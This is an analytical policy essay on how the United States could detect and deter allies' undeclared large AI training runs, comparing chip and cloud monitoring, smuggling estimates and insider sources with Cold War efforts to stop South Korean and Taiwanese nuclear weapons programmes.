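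Cloud services vary in how much the customer depends on the American company. In the mildest version, the American company runs everything and the customer gets extra controls, such as holding its own encryption keys. In another, a local company operates the service with American technology. Two French companies do this. S3NS, which is majority-owned by the defence company Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu uses Microsoft's. The strictest version, used mostly by defence and intelligence agencies, runs on the customer's premises with no connection to the provider's global network. Each step towards local control slows a cut-off. Microsoft could close an ordinary account in a day, but a locally run system keeps working until it needs updates, spare parts or newer chips. The American company also sees less of what the customer is doing, so the patron loses information. The customer still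 depends on the next generation of chips and software, but withholding those takes years to have an effect.

Nvidia sells "AI factories", complete data centres for AI that the local telecoms company often operates. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 25 countries with such projects by June 2026 and cite roughly $30 billion in sovereign AI sales for Nvidia, about 14% of its revenue. They report that customers can install some of these systems in as little as 90 days. Washington would have to start when the order is placed, because the pace at which it dealt with South Korea would otherwise be far too slow.

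OpenAI offers governments access to its models, adapted to local languages and sometimes running in local data centres, but does not let them inspect or modify the underlying system. The Stanford group found 18 such national initiatives under way in June 2026. It also noted that OpenAI had itself decided to shelve Stargate UK, its British data-centre project. The British government lost something it was counting on, though Washington had apparently asked for nothing in return. An ally's dependence on a company gives that company's government leverage only if the government can order the cut-off and lift it once the ally complies.

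Threats made for other reasons also weaken this leverage. In November 2026 Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, and The National reported that this could speed up home-grown AI in the Gulf. After a summit in Paris the following month, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, complained that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. She called for investment "where the risks of dependency are the greatest" (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). If allies expect Washington to use its suppliers in trade disputes, they will pay for alternatives, and a threat to cut off supplies will be less effective when the issue is a dangerous model.

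### What the ally could withhold in return

In the 1970s the United States valued its bases in South Korea, and South Korean troops had fought beside Americans in Vietnam until 1973. Breaking with South Korea would have harmed the United States politically. But no American industry would have stopped if South Korean or Taiwanese factories had closed.

American AI companies depend on allied factories. The chips the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes for Nvidia need stacks of very fast memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of this memory, and the American company Micron is a third supplier. Both the chip and memory factories need machines from the Dutch company ASML. A complete halt in Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands would stop or severely slow the growth of American AI computing, though existing data centres would keep running.

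It is less clear whether an allied government could order such a halt. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, map 137 elements of the AI supply chain and distinguish those a country's companies supply from those produced on its territory. Swiss companies, for example, supply nine elements, but only one of the nine is produced in Switzerland. They stress that neither kind of link shows that the government is in control. Taiwan has both TSMC and most of its factories, which gives Taipei more control than most governments have. Even so, stopping TSMC's exports would severely damage Taiwan's economy and anger countries that buy its chips, at a time when Taiwan needs allies.

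A full embargo by an ally is therefore unlikely, but American officials would have to allow for smaller disruptions. A threat works when the ally expects to lose more than the programme is worth and believes that the patron will carry it out. In 1976 Washington would have lost some reactor sales and a good deal of trust by doing so. Carrying out a threat against Taiwan today might also delay chips that American companies need. The ally knows this and can reasonably doubt that Washington would go far. Small, specific threats, such as holding up one laboratory's order, remain believable because they give the ally little reason to retaliate.

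Taiwan's case is also the oddest, because the island's factories supply Nvidia, so a threat to withdraw protection would put America's own chip supply at risk. TSMC is now investing $265 billion in Arizona, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026), and Washington is pressing for more production to move. In 2025, when the plan was smaller, the company expected about 30% of its most advanced capacity to end up there. As more capacity moves, Washington can more easily threaten to withdraw protection, so Taipei has good reason to keep the best processes at home.

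The Dutch lithography company ASML owns a large part of Mistral, which complicates any pressure on the French laboratory. A measure that damaged Mistral would also damage its main investor, the sole supplier of EUV machines to Intel, Samsung and TSMC. ASML could hardly refuse to supply them, however, because it earns only about 1% of its revenue in Europe, according to IO+, and its American subsidiary builds the light sources for its EUV machines. The Dutch government is less constrained, and both it and the French government are opposing the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing in China.

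Mutual dependence may help a patron reassure its ally. Hayes and Moon thought Park gave up his nuclear weapons programme mainly because Washington had convinced him that it would stay. An American government that relies on Korean memory and Taiwanese chips has an obvious reason to stay, so its reassurances should be easier to believe than Nixon's were. They would do most for an ally that wanted advanced military AI because it feared abandonment, and little for one that wanted to sell a better model than OpenAI's.

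### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Washington has also been building a formal group around the AI supply chain. Pax Silica began in December 2025, when Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel signed its founding declaration with the United States. By June 2026 it had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. A membership list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) includes South Korea, the UAE, the UK and the EU, but not France or Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) describes Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant". Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a joint statement with the United States in January and sent a deputy minister to the June summit.

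On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Anews, citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. In the full text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories agree to protect sensitive technology, including software and knowledge, whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. They also agree to protect critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and data networks. The text calls AI "super intelligence", and a footnote explains that some participants mean artificial intelligence by this.

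The signatories "affirm" a shared endeavour and declare a common understanding but take on no legal duties, which The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* contrasts with NATO's mutual-defence treaty. The declaration also has no clause on reporting or limiting members' own training runs, models or data centres. Washington could cite it if a South Korean company secretly passed a model's weights to a hostile state, but would find very little in it to cite if the company trained a dangerous model at home and kept it there. The definition of sensitive technology does mention "misuse" that could endanger the participants. American officials, who once relied on a "tortured interpretation" of a reactor agreement, might try to build on that word, but they would be stretching a text about protecting technology from outsiders.

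Other Pax Silica commitments make such a reading harder. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a related declaration on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that they committed themselves to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* also calls for "reducing excessive dependencies". At the launch, according to VOA (2026), the State Department spoke of "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use it to pressure other countries. American officials probably had China in mind, but an ally could quote the same words to object to American pressure.

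The club could still become useful for monitoring. The signatories plan five working groups, and the one on the security and resilience of AI could in principle discuss reporting. Pax Pass, a cargo-checking system backed by $50 million of American aid according to Focus Taiwan, is due to start in Panama. Bean thinks its real-time tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. It might record that a shipment of chips had reached an ally, but not what the ally then did with them.

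## Looking for undeclared AI work from outside

A patron has to notice the work it objects to before it can use its leverage. In the 1970s Washington noticed such work largely by watching what its allies tried to buy.

### What foreign purchases gave away

To separate plutonium in quantity, a country needs heavily shielded rooms, remotely operated machinery, and engineers who have built such a plant before. Only a few countries could supply all of this in 1975, and South Korea went to France. The French company needed its government's approval, and the sale also required a safeguards agreement between France, South Korea and the IAEA, which took effect that September. Several foreign governments and an international agency therefore knew about the plant before it was built. Washington could also press the sellers, not just the buyer. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated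 to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* credits Canadian and French help, along with American pressure, for stopping the sale. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that together they had delivered a "knockout blow".

Taiwan was more discreet, but in the summer of 1976 Washington learned that it had been talking to European firms about reprocessing. Taiwan's September promise followed. In both cases the buyer had to deal with foreigners, and the negotiations took long enough for word to reach the Americans.

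Purchases revealed much less about work that an ally could do with its own people and ordinary laboratory equipment. An American team had to visit Taiwan to find the laser enrichment research of 1978. The South Korean physicist working on a weapon design in 1972 needed to buy very little.

AI chips are at least as hard to make as a reprocessing plant, and even fewer companies can make them. But Nvidia sells them by the million, and an order from a Korean telecoms company or a French start-up is ordinary business. A single reprocessing plant was enough to alarm American officials, whereas a chip order can look suspicious only because of its size, buyer or destination. Observers therefore have to count chips, which is much harder than noticing that a country wants something unusual.

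### What an outsider can see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), the usual starting point, lists ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre. Three are inspections and two rely on features built into chips, so all five need somebody's agreement. A patron could use the other five on its own: satellites and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence, and whistleblowers. The list omits cloud companies' records, which may be the best source on an ally that rents its chips.

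**Sales and customs.** Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers know whom they sold to, but they publish little, so Epoch AI has to estimate most chip sales from the makers' revenue and likely prices. The US Commerce Department holds the export licences, which are normally confidential. A congressional committee released some of them in November 2026, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* notes that they show only approvals, not how many chips were shipped. Far fewer chips can arrive than were approved. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, one of the two main models on the licences, had entered mainland China.

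The exporting and importing countries normally both record a shipment, so an analyst can compare their customs figures. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how the two customs offices classify goods, and the servers may not have contained AI chips.

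Searching the records for named chips finds much less. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026), a report for the American non-profit C4ADS, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the search turned up 56 chips that Chinese institutions had bought over about seven months, and $13.4 million of chips that went through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia over four years. Kondi found the billions of dollars only by tracing who owned one large importer. An ally could also avoid customs records by using chips it already had or made itself.

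**Satellites.** Commercial satellites can make out objects less than a metre across, and intelligence agencies have better ones. Satellite images can show a data centre under construction, its cooling units and its power connection, and infrared sensors can detect its waste heat. Wasil and colleagues note that an owner could put the site underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. It would be simpler to place the chips in an existing data centre, since satellite images show only the roof.

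**Electricity.** Grid operators and power companies know how much power a site draws, which limits how much computing it can do. A patron would need the ally's cooperation or a spy to see the readings, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them. Even a rough figure can be useful. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers. These would have needed more than 100 megawatts (MW), and Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred in total, so the servers had probably gone elsewhere.

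A cloud company knows which account rented how many chips, for how long, and who paid. When an ally rents from Amazon or Microsoft, an American company holds this record. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute unless providers are made to identify their customers, and the same holds for an ally. An American licensing rule of November 2026 partly meets this need. The records would miss chips that the ally's own companies operate, and a customer can use a front company or split a training run among several providers. The records also do not show what the customer trained.

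**Money.** Banks already alert governments to suspicious payments, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that they could also flag large purchases of AI hardware. Company filings can reveal unusual arrangements for getting hardware. Grunewald cites Chinese filings according to which Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. A ministry that paid for a military project from a secret budget would leave no such trail.

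Later work has put less weight on outside observation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use inside the data centre. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements.

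They also separate two questions that the catalogue tends to combine. An inspector has to know whether the owner has accounted for all activity in the known data centres, and whether hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips exist. Outside signals mostly help with the second question. Of the six layers, national intelligence is the only one that Baker and colleagues say may be feasible for one country acting alone, and they call its effectiveness unclear.

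### How large a forbidden run would look

A rough calculation shows which of the two questions matters more. Suppose an ally trains a model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, about three-quarters of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, and takes 90 days over it. At 35% of full speed, towards the low end of the usual range, an H100, the 2022 Nvidia chip of the earlier example, performs about $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so the run needs

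$$\frac{5 \times 10^{25}}{90 \times 86{,}400 \times 3.5 \times 10^{14}} \approx 18{,}400 \text{ chips}.$$

The chip is rated at 700 watts, and doubling that to allow for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling gives 1.4 kilowatts, so the whole run draws about 26 MW. Real sites use a similar amount per chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that Colossus, the largest AI cluster in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 MW. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which would put the run at 28 MW. The paper equates Colossus's demand with that of 250,000 households, so 26 MW would supply roughly 21,000.

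The first phase of the UAE's campus is to have a capacity of one gigawatt (1,000 MW). The forbidden run would take 2.6% of that capacity for three months, or all of it for a little over two days. Nobody can hide a gigawatt campus, but it is hard to tell from outside what its chips are doing. A grid operator watching the site's total demand could hardly pick out a 2.6% change, because hot weather might cause one that large by increasing the need for cooling. Power readings also do not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering the public's questions with an old one.

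A separate 26 MW building would not stand out much either. Business Today reports that Malaysia has announced 61 data-centre projects since 2023, with a potential demand of 8.35 gigawatts. They average about 137 MW each, roughly five times what the run needs. An analyst could probably find the 26 MW building in a satellite image but would have no particular reason to suspect it.

Finding the building becomes difficult again as hardware and training methods improve. With the newer chips in South Korea's order, at 2 kilowatts each and the same 35%, the run would need about 7,300 chips and 15 MW. If training methods also improve threefold a year, after two years a model of the same ability would take about 800 chips and less than 2 MW, which a university or a large factory could supply without anyone noticing. The patron therefore knows where to look for the largest runs, though it cannot see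 what is happening there, but it may not know where to look for a run that only repeats what the leading companies did two years earlier.

### Counting chips in practice

A patron could still try to track how many chips an ally has. Chip smuggling to China is the best available test of such counting, because the US government, journalists and several research groups have all tried to measure it.

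The most detailed public attempt is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Its first method starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The method lowers this figure because some allegations may be false or overstated, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by how much each seems to sell. Combining the two, the paper estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

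The largest uncertainty in the first method is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI estimated this share at 10% to 80%, with a middle value of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power on the list of allegations. The second method gives an even wider range because both the number of sellers and how much each sells are uncertain.

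Grunewald and a colleague, Tim Fist, made an earlier estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended it. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) gives an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports one from SemiAnalysis, a chip research company.

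| Who made it | Period | Estimate | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips (20,000 to 800,000) | Number of sellers multiplied by sales per seller |
| Zakaria, ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) | Projection from the CNAS figure |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Known cases, scaled up, blended with a count of sellers |
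| SemiAnalysis | "Recent years", as of November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts of hardware | Its own model of chip production and destinations |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 276,000 chips | Assumes that smugglers take 4% of planned American output |

The overlap between the estimates offers limited reassurance, because Zakaria and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS work and the Institute for Progress figure is an assumption. SemiAnalysis gives no chip count, and 1.5 gigawatts could mean anything from about 750,000 to just over two million chips, depending on the chip model and whether the power figure includes cooling.

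These margins are all far too wide for a patron looking for a run on 18,400 chips. Epoch AI's range spans about 70 times that number. Even the count of legally sold chips has had errors on this scale. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake in its ownership figures that had inflated the world total by about one million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That is a respectable margin for an estimate of the world's computing power, but it equals enough chips for more than 50 such runs.

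A government can do better than a research group because it can demand records and send inspectors, as the Megaspeed case shows. Megaspeed is a Singapore company, founded in 2023, that rents out AI chips in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. According to a joint statement from the Department of Justice and the Commerce Department (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and inspected the company with the Singaporean police in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month.

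In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the government's request and found about 86,000 chips. Grunewald reports that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that, after visiting more warehouses, it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many were in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the joint statement announced no charges.

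Stopping the sales did not fully work either. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Bloomberg found further imports after Nvidia's cut-off. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving chips for eight months, and Nvidia's reply that the Commerce Department had given permission. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

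The 50,000 chips that the audit failed to find are more than twice as many as the forbidden run would need. A year later the public still could not tell whether they had been in a warehouse or in China, although investigators had the seller's books and the help of the local police. An allied government that was hiding chips would not send its police to help. Inspectors must also check that they are counting the right machines. In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors allege that the defendants set up substitute servers and moved identification labels between machines to deceive auditors.

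Even a perfect count of the chips would not have shown who was using them. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies over the internet, which was generally legal at the time. A company in another country could have trained its models on chips that were exactly where the records put them.

Some of this is too pessimistic for an ally. Smugglers bring chips to China in secret because the sale is illegal, but South Korea and France order theirs openly, and most of what they own will appear in somebody's accounts. The patron would therefore start with a reasonably good estimate of the total. The grey market still matters because an ally could use it to secretly buy another, say, 20,000 chips.

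### How often nuclear estimates were wrong

American agencies spent decades estimating foreign nuclear programmes, using spy satellites, intercepted messages and much larger budgets than any AI research group has. Their record is mixed, and some of their mistakes are useful lessons for detecting undeclared AI work.

The purchases in South Korea and Taiwan gave warning years before either country could have had a bomb. Estimates of when a country would get a bomb were much less reliable. The two American forecasts for South Korea, made within a few months of each other, differed by at least five years. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test took place eight weeks later. India's test in 1974 surprised Washington. During the Second World War, American and British scientists had erred in the other direction, fearing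 that Germany was ahead of them when it was far behind.

An observer of data centres would be likely to make the same kind of mistake that American analysts made before China's first nuclear test, when they identified the right buildings but misjudged what was happening in one of them. By August 1964, satellite photographs had convinced the analysts that a site in the Chinese desert was for nuclear testing and would be ready in about two months. They still doubted that China would test before the end of the year, because they expected a plutonium bomb and thought China lacked the material for one. China was instead making enriched uranium at a plant the Americans knew about but believed to be unfinished, and it exploded a uranium device on 16 October.

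Something similar happened in Iraq, where IAEA inspectors regularly visited the country's main nuclear research centre in the 1980s. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly in undeclared buildings at the same centre. American intelligence had missed most of it. In October 2002 the agencies overcorrected and judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because it had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most of them thought were for enrichment centrifuges. The tubes were for rockets, as analysts at the Energy Department, who knew more about centrifuges, had said at the time. Foreign purchases were better evidence in 1975 because a reprocessing plant has only one use, whereas aluminium tubes, like AI chips, have several.

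Intelligence cases mostly become famous by going wrong, so these well-known ones can't be used to estimate an error rate. They do suggest how large the errors can be, and the size matters more for AI. Washington could be wrong by five years about South Korea and still stop the plant, because nobody had started building it. If a patron noticed an ally's forbidden model a year late, anyone could probably download a model of similar ability by then.

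## Getting information from people inside

A patron that might otherwise notice a forbidden AI model a year late would do better to hear about the plan from someone involved. Washington learned a good deal this way in South Korea and Taiwan. Spies supplied only part of this information, and the evidence about them is thin.

### What people told the Americans about South Korea

The earliest warnings came through ordinary contacts. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) includes a July 1974 telegram in which the American embassy reported a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. Embassy staff had been talking to South Korean diplomats, and one told them that the defence ministry and intelligence service opposed ratifying the NPT.

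In November a report to Kissinger went much further. Park had reportedly told Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977, and had told an industrial conference that he wanted long-range missiles to retaliate against North Korea. The journalists had learned something important without being anyone's agents. But Park may have exaggerated his plans. The CIA concluded in 1978 that in late 1974 he had decided only to acquire the means to build bombs, not to build them. It also thought that a burst of South Korean talk about nuclear weapons in 1977 was partly meant to pressure Washington, and Park may have had the same purpose when he spoke to the journalists.

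Officials of other countries helped too. A French diplomat told the head of the American arms control agency that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, the first confirmation the Americans had received. A headline in the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017) credits a CIA officer, Richard Lawless, with discovering the secret programme in early 1975. Kissinger had received a report the previous November, so Lawless probably found firmer evidence of something Washington already suspected.

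According to the study that Hayes and Moon summarise, the CIA knew by 1978 that about fifty scientists and technicians had worked on nuclear warheads in Project 890, and that they had "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence". The missile team had more than 250 people. The CIA also knew that the engineers had decided against using American technology to adapt the missile's tracking radar because doing so might expose the programme, and that members of Park's staff expected Washington to tolerate a South Korean bomb eventually, as it seemed to tolerate Israel's. A satellite could not have supplied any of this. Some of it may have come from intercepted messages or from American firms that dealt with the missile engineers, but people inside are the most likely source of the information about the squabbling and the staff's reasoning.

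The same study shows the limits of such knowledge. The CIA had no specific information on the type of warhead and was not certain where South Korea had installed some of its test equipment. It may also have misjudged O Won-chol, a senior aide to Park. It described him as one of the officials who turned against the weapons work in late 1975, but some historians place him among the work's chief protectors. An official who wanted American goodwill would have had good reason to present himself as an opponent.

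Nobody outside the American government can say how many agents the CIA had in Seoul. The CIA released its 1975 study of South Korea's capabilities only in October 2024, with passages removed. The codes beside some of the gaps refer to an exemption that protects intelligence sources and methods. That exemption covers wiretaps as well as people, so the codes do not prove that there was a spy.

### Taiwan before Chang Hsien-yi

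The first known informant in Taiwan was Hsu Cho-yun, a history professor with friends in the security bureaucracy. *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr, 1999) describes how he told the American embassy in June 1966 that Chiang Kai-shek was personally behind a weapons project run by the military's Chungshan institute, and that the vice minister of defence thought the project impractical. Two months earlier, an American on a visiting IAEA team had reported that a power company official wanted advice on a site for an extra reactor, and that the request seemed to come from the military. In November 1972 a West German diplomat told the State Department that Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with a German firm.

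Several of these sources spoke up because people in Taipei disagreed about the project. Chiang's science adviser, Wu Ta-you, also opposed it, and thought it would lead to a confrontation with the United States. In 1973 American officials planned to send a "study group", partly to find out who belonged to the "coterie" that favoured nuclear weapons. The embassy offered to send relevant information "through separate channels", which Burr takes to mean the CIA's station in Taipei.

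The visits to INER that followed let American experts meet the scientists as well as see the equipment. When a team explained Washington's stricter attitude in early 1977, INER's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes", according to a cable Burr quotes. That May the ambassador passed on rumours of discontent in the "nuclear leadership" and suggested ways to strengthen the "moderates". Burr says that the CIA recruited agents inside Taiwan's nuclear establishment, but calls the intelligence side of the story obscure.

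### Chang Hsien-yi

Chang was an army officer whom the military picked for nuclear training. He told Cheung that in 1969 or 1970, while he was at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a man phoned, said he was with a company interested in nuclear power, and invited him to lunch. Chang declined, and learned only years later that the caller was from the CIA. He took a doctorate in Tennessee, returned to Taiwan in 1977, and led INER's work on computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. The CIA approached him again while he was visiting the United States in 1980, gave him a lie-detector test to make sure he was not a double agent, and used him for occasional tasks. From 1984 he was a regular informant. A CIA officer he knew as "Mark" met him every few months in safe houses around Taipei, where Chang confirmed other intelligence, described new projects, and handed over photographs of documents.

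In January 1988 Chang sent his wife and children on holiday to Japan and flew to the United States the next day on a false passport from the CIA, as he recounts in the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*. He says he took no documents because the Americans already had the evidence and needed him only "to corroborate it". The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) gives another reason for getting him out. His information was so specific that Taiwanese intelligence could have identified him as the source, and a trial would have embarrassed both governments.

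Most of these details come from Chang himself, about thirty years or more after the events, and his accounts differ slightly. He told the BBC that he began to doubt the programme after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, but according to the dates he gave Cheung, he had already been a regular informant for two years. He told Cheung that the accident strengthened a conviction he already held, since he feared that a Taiwanese bomb would bring a Chinese attack.

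His role as a CIA source is on firmer ground. In March 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) repeated a New York Times report that he had been a "top-level informant". Burr still called him an "alleged" agent in 1999, but the National Security Archive, which publishes his collections, now says plainly that the CIA's removal of a key figure forced Taiwan to move its research away from weapons. Official documents are scarce. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014), a list of State Department papers on nuclear relations with Taiwan, includes one about press coverage of Chang's case, while several other titles remain classified. (The list dates this paper to March 1987, ten months before he left, which is presumably a slip for 1988.)

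Who informed Washington before Chang can only be inferred. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a summary of Albright's history, says that Chang was not a spy in the 1970s and that somebody else probably was. This seems likely, given Burr's statement about recruited agents. But the American embassies in The Hague and Brussels were also reporting on Taiwan's approaches to European firms in 1976, so some information that appears to have come from a spy may have come from a salesman at one of those firms.

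Albright told Cheung that Chang gave Washington evidence Taiwan could not deny. Chang could also report things outsiders could not see. In 1985, according to the Institute, General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute to become able to produce weapons within three to six months, and such an order requires no purchase that a foreign supplier might notice. Even so, Chang had been a regular informant for about three years before Washington decided to close the programme. The Institute attributes the timing to politics in Taipei, where President Chiang was dying and the Reagan administration feared that Hau would seize power and order a bomb built.

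### Why these programmes were easy to see into

Both programmes were concentrated in a few places. A deputy director of INER could know about most of Taiwan's nuclear work, and one vice president of South Korea's Agency for Defense Development ran all of Project 890, though he kept its teams apart. The order came from the top, so anyone near the top knew what the work was for.

The scientists also stayed for a long time. Chang spent about twenty years in Taiwan's programme, so the CIA could lose interest in him after an unsuccessful telephone call and try again a decade later. Many of the scientists had trained abroad, which helped both the programme and the CIA. Chang said that Taiwan's students in the United States all knew they were there to learn skills for weapons work. *Difficulties in Determining if Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation*, a report by the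 American government's auditors, the GAO, concluded that there was no way to establish the trainees' true intentions. But the CIA knew where to find the students, and they had colleagues and friends in America. South Korea's Agency for Defense Development also recruited South Korean scientists from abroad.

Some of this holds for AI. Few organisations in any allied country can train a large model, and many of their engineers have studied in the United States or worked for American companies. Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. Researchers also publish, change jobs and talk to former colleagues, so an American company can often guess roughly what a rival is working on without spying.

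Short stays at AI laboratories are a disadvantage for the patron, because an engineer who dislikes a project can resign, find another well-paid job within weeks, and no longer know what the laboratory is doing. Knowledge of a project's purpose is also more scattered than in a nuclear programme. A model's developers may never hear of a military copy, whereas anyone running a reprocessing plant at INER would have had some idea of what the plutonium was for.

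### Six kinds of AI insider

The table assumes that the insider works in an allied country and that the patron is the United States.

| Insider | What the person could know | Loyalty owed to | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited agent in a laboratory | Size and purpose of training runs, test results, plans for release | Openly the employer, secretly the patron | Usually a crime under the ally's law |
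| Whistleblower | The same, within one team | The employer by contract, the public by conscience | Often protected when reporting to the ally's own authorities, but not to a foreign government |
| Seconded evaluator | Whatever the laboratory shows, and what its staff let slip | The evaluating organisation, with a duty of confidence to the host | Lawful within the terms of access |
| AI safety institute staff | Results for models that companies submit | The ally's government | Governments may share results if company agreements and secrecy laws allow |
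| Cloud or chip supplier's engineer | Number of chips, workload, faults, but seldom the content | The supplier | Bound by confidentiality, though American authorities can demand records from American companies |
| Investor with a board seat | Budgets, large purchases, strategy | The company on whose board the person sits | Passing on secrets may breach a director's duties |

**Recruited agents** could know the most, but they take time. It took about fourteen years from the CIA's call to Chang for him to become a regular informant, and a forbidden AI capability may become commonplace within a year or two. The CIA would therefore need to recruit people before it had any reason to suspect their employers. An agent in an AI laboratory can also copy the weights, which gives the ally a reason to suspect theft. Taiwan never had that reason, since the United States had no use for INER's plutonium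 research.

**Whistleblowers** have gained some legal protection since 2024, when the press reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a promise not to criticise the company and risking their shares. OpenAI then withdrew the condition. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would stop American employers from punishing staff or contractors who report security lapses, breaches of federal law, or serious dangers to public safety or national security. An employment contract could not waive this protection. California's narrower SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the gravest risks at the largest developers, if they report to state or federal authorities or to managers with power to act.

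The European Union opened a reporting channel to its AI Office in November 2025, and since August 2026 its general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. An engineer at Mistral could use the channel, but the report would go to Brussels or a French authority, and Washington would learn of it only if they shared it. The AI Act also exempts systems used solely for military or national security purposes, so the channel would not help someone working on a classified project for the French armed forces. And since no ally has agreed to a limit on training runs, an engineer who reported a large run might be reporting something legal.

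A patron could ask allies to protect whistleblowers and share what they report, which again would be a small treaty. Or it could offer to resettle the whistleblower in the United States, as it did for Chang. This would be much easier for an AI engineer, who could take a job in California, but a confidentiality agreement with the old employer would still apply.

**Seconded evaluators** are outside experts who work inside a laboratory and test its models there. Taiwan offered something close to this in October 1976, when Premier Chiang Ching-kuo proposed that American scientists live there at his government's expense and "work anywhere in the nuclear field". The American ambassador, Leonard Unger, had doubts, partly because the arrangement might suggest that Washington was dissatisfied with the IAEA's inspectors. He proposed periodic visits instead. Chiang repeated the offer in 1978, and Unger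 then found it more useful. An ally that wants to clear its name may invite people in, but it still has some control over what they see. When Americans visited the Chungshan institute in 1978, the general in charge did not want them there at all, and afterwards they could not rule out similar work elsewhere.

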